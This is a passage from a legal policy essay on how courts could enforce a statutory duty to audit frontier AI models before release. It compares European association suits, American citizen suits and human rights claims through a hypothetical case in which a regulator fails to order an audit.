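The law would need to say how closely a judge should examine the regulator's work. The judge might ask only whether the regulator followed the required steps, or also whether its reasons fit the evidence, or whether its conclusion was correct. Metcalf and colleagues describe American lawsuits over environmental impact assessments, in which claimants may challenge an assessment's scope, its methods or the final decision. Judges often decide these cases by asking whether officials followed proper scientific procedures, without settling the science themselves.

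The same approach would work for an AI audit. An organisation might complain that the auditors never tested whether the model could break into computer systems, or that they tested it without the software tools its customers use. A judge can decide whether the regulator dealt with such a criticism, but the statute should leave it to the regulator to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

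Some cases will still require technical knowledge. In the United States, each side normally brings its own experts. Federal judges assess the experts' methods under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), considering whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, and whether specialists generally accept it. Metcalf and colleagues warn that peer review and acceptance can be serious barriers where specialists still dispute the methods. Safety tests for frontier models change quickly, so a good test may be too new to satisfy a judge.

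A court can appoint its own expert so that a small organisation does not have to pay for one, although many of the best-qualified people work or have worked for AI developers. Sweden's environmental courts also include judges with technical training. A specialised court like this makes sense if a country expects a steady stream of cases. With only a few frontier releases a year, a list of independent experts who disclose their financial interests would probably be enough.

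If a judge reads dangerous test results in private, the results stay secret, but nobody can challenge the regulator's account of them. In Germany, a separate panel of judges decides whether an authority may withhold documents, and if it sides with the authority, the trial judges do not see them either. In some British national security cases, a *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party but may not discuss the material with them.

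A special advocate assisted by a cleared technical expert seems the best option for AI, since a lawyer alone might not notice that a test was badly designed. The organisation would still be at a disadvantage, because it could not correct a mistake it never heard about. In many cases, though, the dangerous details will be irrelevant. For example, there is no need to keep secret whether a regulator ordered an audit.

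### Deadlines, costs and remedies

Sixty days' notice is a short wait in a dispute over a power station, but an AI developer could release a model before it ends. For some breaches of its rules on hazardous air pollutants, the Clean Air Act already allows claimants to sue immediately after giving notice. An AI statute could set a normal notice period of two weeks and waive the wait when a release is imminent. It should also set a deadline for suing, so that developers know when an old omission can no longer lead to a lawsuit. Germany's one-year limit is reasonable, provided the regulator publishes what it has and has not done.

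Opponents will argue that lawsuits would hold back a country's developers while those elsewhere advance. Much of this is an objection to the audit requirement, because a regulator that orders an audit on time gives nobody a reason to sue over a missing one. A lawsuit adds its own delay if the court halts a release while it considers the case. A regulator worried about being sued might also order wider audits than it needs to. German associations have contested only a tiny share of transport projects, but this record is less reassuring for AI because there are so few frontier models that a single well-funded group could challenge every release.

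Courts can limit the delay by choosing narrower remedies. They can order the regulator to act by a certain date and leave the model in use, or stop the developer from offering it to new customers until the audit is complete. Only evidence of serious danger would justify a full suspension, and a suspension works only while the developer controls the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people will have copied them, and a court can't recall the copies.

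The legislature can make the loser pay both sides' legal costs, let each side pay its own, or treat claimants more favourably. Loser-pays rules discourage weak claims, but they also discourage good claims by poor organisations, which is why England caps what an environmental claimant can owe. American environmental statutes let judges award a successful claimant its lawyers' and experts' fees, so an organisation without much money can bring a sound case. Courts may also demand a financial guarantee from a claimant who wants an interim order. An AI statute should cap that guarantee, because one large enough to cover a frontier developer's lost sales would bankrupt almost any organisation.

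### The missing audit under an Aarhus-style statute

Suppose a statute provides that the regulator *shall* order an independent audit of every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power before the model is released. A developer tells the regulator about a new model in January and releases it on 1 March. By 1 December, the regulator has still not ordered an audit. An association that has worked on AI safety for four years decides to sue.

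Under a statute built like the European model, an association can easily establish standing by showing that it is recognised, that AI safety is within its field and that it is suing within a year. It does not have to find a member harmed by the AI model.

The duty is clear, but the regulator might still defend itself. It might argue that the duty was to order an audit before release, so there is nothing left to perform. A judge would probably reject this, because otherwise the regulator could escape every duty by waiting, but the drafters should state that the duty continues until it is met. The regulator might also claim that the model is a minor update of one that auditors have already examined. If the statute does not define a new model, the judge may need an expert to decide this. A shortage of auditors may justify a few extra weeks, as in the case about water guidelines, but hardly nine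 months of inaction.

The **evidence** mostly needs to show when the developer notified the regulator, when it released the model, whether an audit order exists, and how much computing power went into training. The judge does not need to hear about pathogens or loss of control. The association can request the regulator's file, but Metcalf and colleagues point out that developers largely control what the public can learn about their systems and may prefer not to investigate harms for which they could become liable. The statute should therefore require developers to report training figures and the regulator to keep a public register of audits.

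As a **remedy**, the court might give the regulator 14 days to order the audit and set a date for the auditors to report. The association could also ask for limits on the model in the meantime, but it would need evidence of danger, such as serious incidents since March. Without such incidents, a judge would probably leave the model in use. Nine months of public use with no known harm is only weak evidence that the model is safe, but it is a reason for caution about an emergency ban.

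Winning this order does not guarantee any change to the model. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research on New York City's rules for auditing AI bias, which established compliance with a procedure but left other mechanisms to correct problems. Our hypothetical regulator could receive an alarming audit and take no action. A national statute therefore needs to require, as suggested for a treaty, that the regulator issue a reasoned decision on every assessment, and to let the association challenge that decision too.

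Finally, suppose the association spends £60,000 on its **costs** and the regulator spends £80,000. If the statute adopts England's standard caps for organisations in environmental cases, a losing association would pay its own £60,000 and £10,000 of the regulator's costs, or £70,000 in total. Without a cap, it could owe up to £140,000. If it wins under the caps, it recovers up to £35,000 and is still at least £25,000 out of pocket, so even a simple, successful case would use up a noticeable part of a small group's budget.

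### The same case as an American citizen suit

Suppose that Congress had passed the audit requirement with a citizen-suit provision copied from the Clean Air Act. The association cannot sue on 1 December unless it gave notice earlier. If it sends notice that day, it can sue at the end of January. If the statute sets no calendar date and the court therefore treats the claim as one about unreasonable delay, the association must wait 180 days, until the end of May. By then the model will have been on the market for almost fifteen months, and its developer may have replaced it. But the notice may also persuade the regulator to order the audit, which would make a lawsuit unnecessary.

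Standing is now the hardest step. The association needs at least one member with a concrete injury, and the lack of an audit is not enough. Metcalf and colleagues explain that later Supreme Court rulings on surveillance and inaccurate personal data confirmed that neither fear of harm nor a bare procedural violation is sufficient. The association also cannot argue that the model will surely harm at least one of its 50,000 members, because the Court rejected a similar statistical argument in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). In 2024 the Court also held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a government policy, so the staff costs that may help the non-profits in California's state courts would probably not help here.

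The association's best hope is to find a member in a position like that of the dam's neighbour. A member hospital might show that attackers are using this model against its computers and are likely to continue. The hospital would have to show that the model itself threatens it, but would not have to prove that an audit would have led to stronger safeguards. That could require experts on how the attackers work and what the model contributes, and the developer's lawyers would contest their methods. The injury requirement, which is supposed to keep judges out of policy, would here draw the court into a technical dispute about the model's dangers that a European judge could avoid.

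Congress could make this easier by requiring the regulator to give the audit report to specified people who need it to protect their networks, such as operators of hospitals and water systems. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that voters had standing to seek information that they believed a statute required a political group to disclose, even though many other voters lacked it too. The Court has since placed more weight on whether missing information has practical consequences. A hospital that cannot configure its defences without the report has a good argument that lacking it has such consequences. This approach also fits Kennedy's opinion, because the statute would name both the injury and the people who suffer it. It would help the general public less, and it would not help someone who fears a catastrophe that no hospital can prepare for.

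If the association establishes standing, the rest of the case goes much as it would in Europe. The words "shall order" leave the regulator no choice, at least if the threshold is a number. If the statute instead covered models that the regulator "considers dangerous", the regulator could say it had not considered this one dangerous, and the claim would probably fail.

The court could order the regulator to commission the audit but could not fine the regulator. A provision copied word for word would not let the court suspend the model in a case against the regulator alone. Congress would also have to ban developers from releasing a model without the audit and allow claimants to sue developers that break the ban, much as the Clean Air Act lets them sue a company that builds a major polluting plant without a required permit.

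The cost rules are better for the association. It normally pays only its own lawyers and experts if it loses, and may recover all of its reasonable costs if it wins. But a long dispute over standing could push its own costs far above £60,000, and few lawyers will take the case for fees they receive only if they win when they expect to lose on standing.

### The same release without the statute

Suppose the legislature never passed the audit requirement. The association would have the same expertise and the model would still be untested, but the nine months would have no legal significance because there would be no deadline. The association would have standing to bring an Aarhus-style claim, but the claim would fail for lack of a legal duty, like the claim about the unregulated substance, and the court would never consider the evidence or the remedy. An American citizen suit would be unavailable,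 because the provision authorizing it would have been part of the missing statute.

If a regulator had a general power, but no duty, to order audits, the association could ask it to use that power and, in many European countries, challenge an irrational or unexplained refusal. The court would probably order the regulator to reconsider, and the regulator could then refuse again with better reasons. An American claim under the citizen-suit provision would fail because the decision to order an audit is discretionary.

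If there is no such power, the association can argue under human rights law that the state has failed to protect life from a known danger. A Dutch court would be more open to this kind of claim from an association than the Strasbourg court, which has so far limited the *KlimaSeniorinnen* conditions to climate cases.

Evidence that was irrelevant to the missing order would now be central to the case, because judges would have to weigh conflicting expert opinions on how dangerous frontier models are and which precautions were reasonable. The audit statute would have let them avoid those questions. The association's safest claim is still that the government never seriously investigated the danger, rather than that this model needed an audit before 1 March.

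If the association wins, the court may declare that the state must set up some form of oversight, but it will probably leave the details to the government, as the Strasbourg court did with Switzerland's climate policy. The government could then pass a law that allows the regulator to order audits but does not require it to. If the next model were released without an audit, the association could write to the regulator, but there would still be no legal duty that it could ask a court to enforce.
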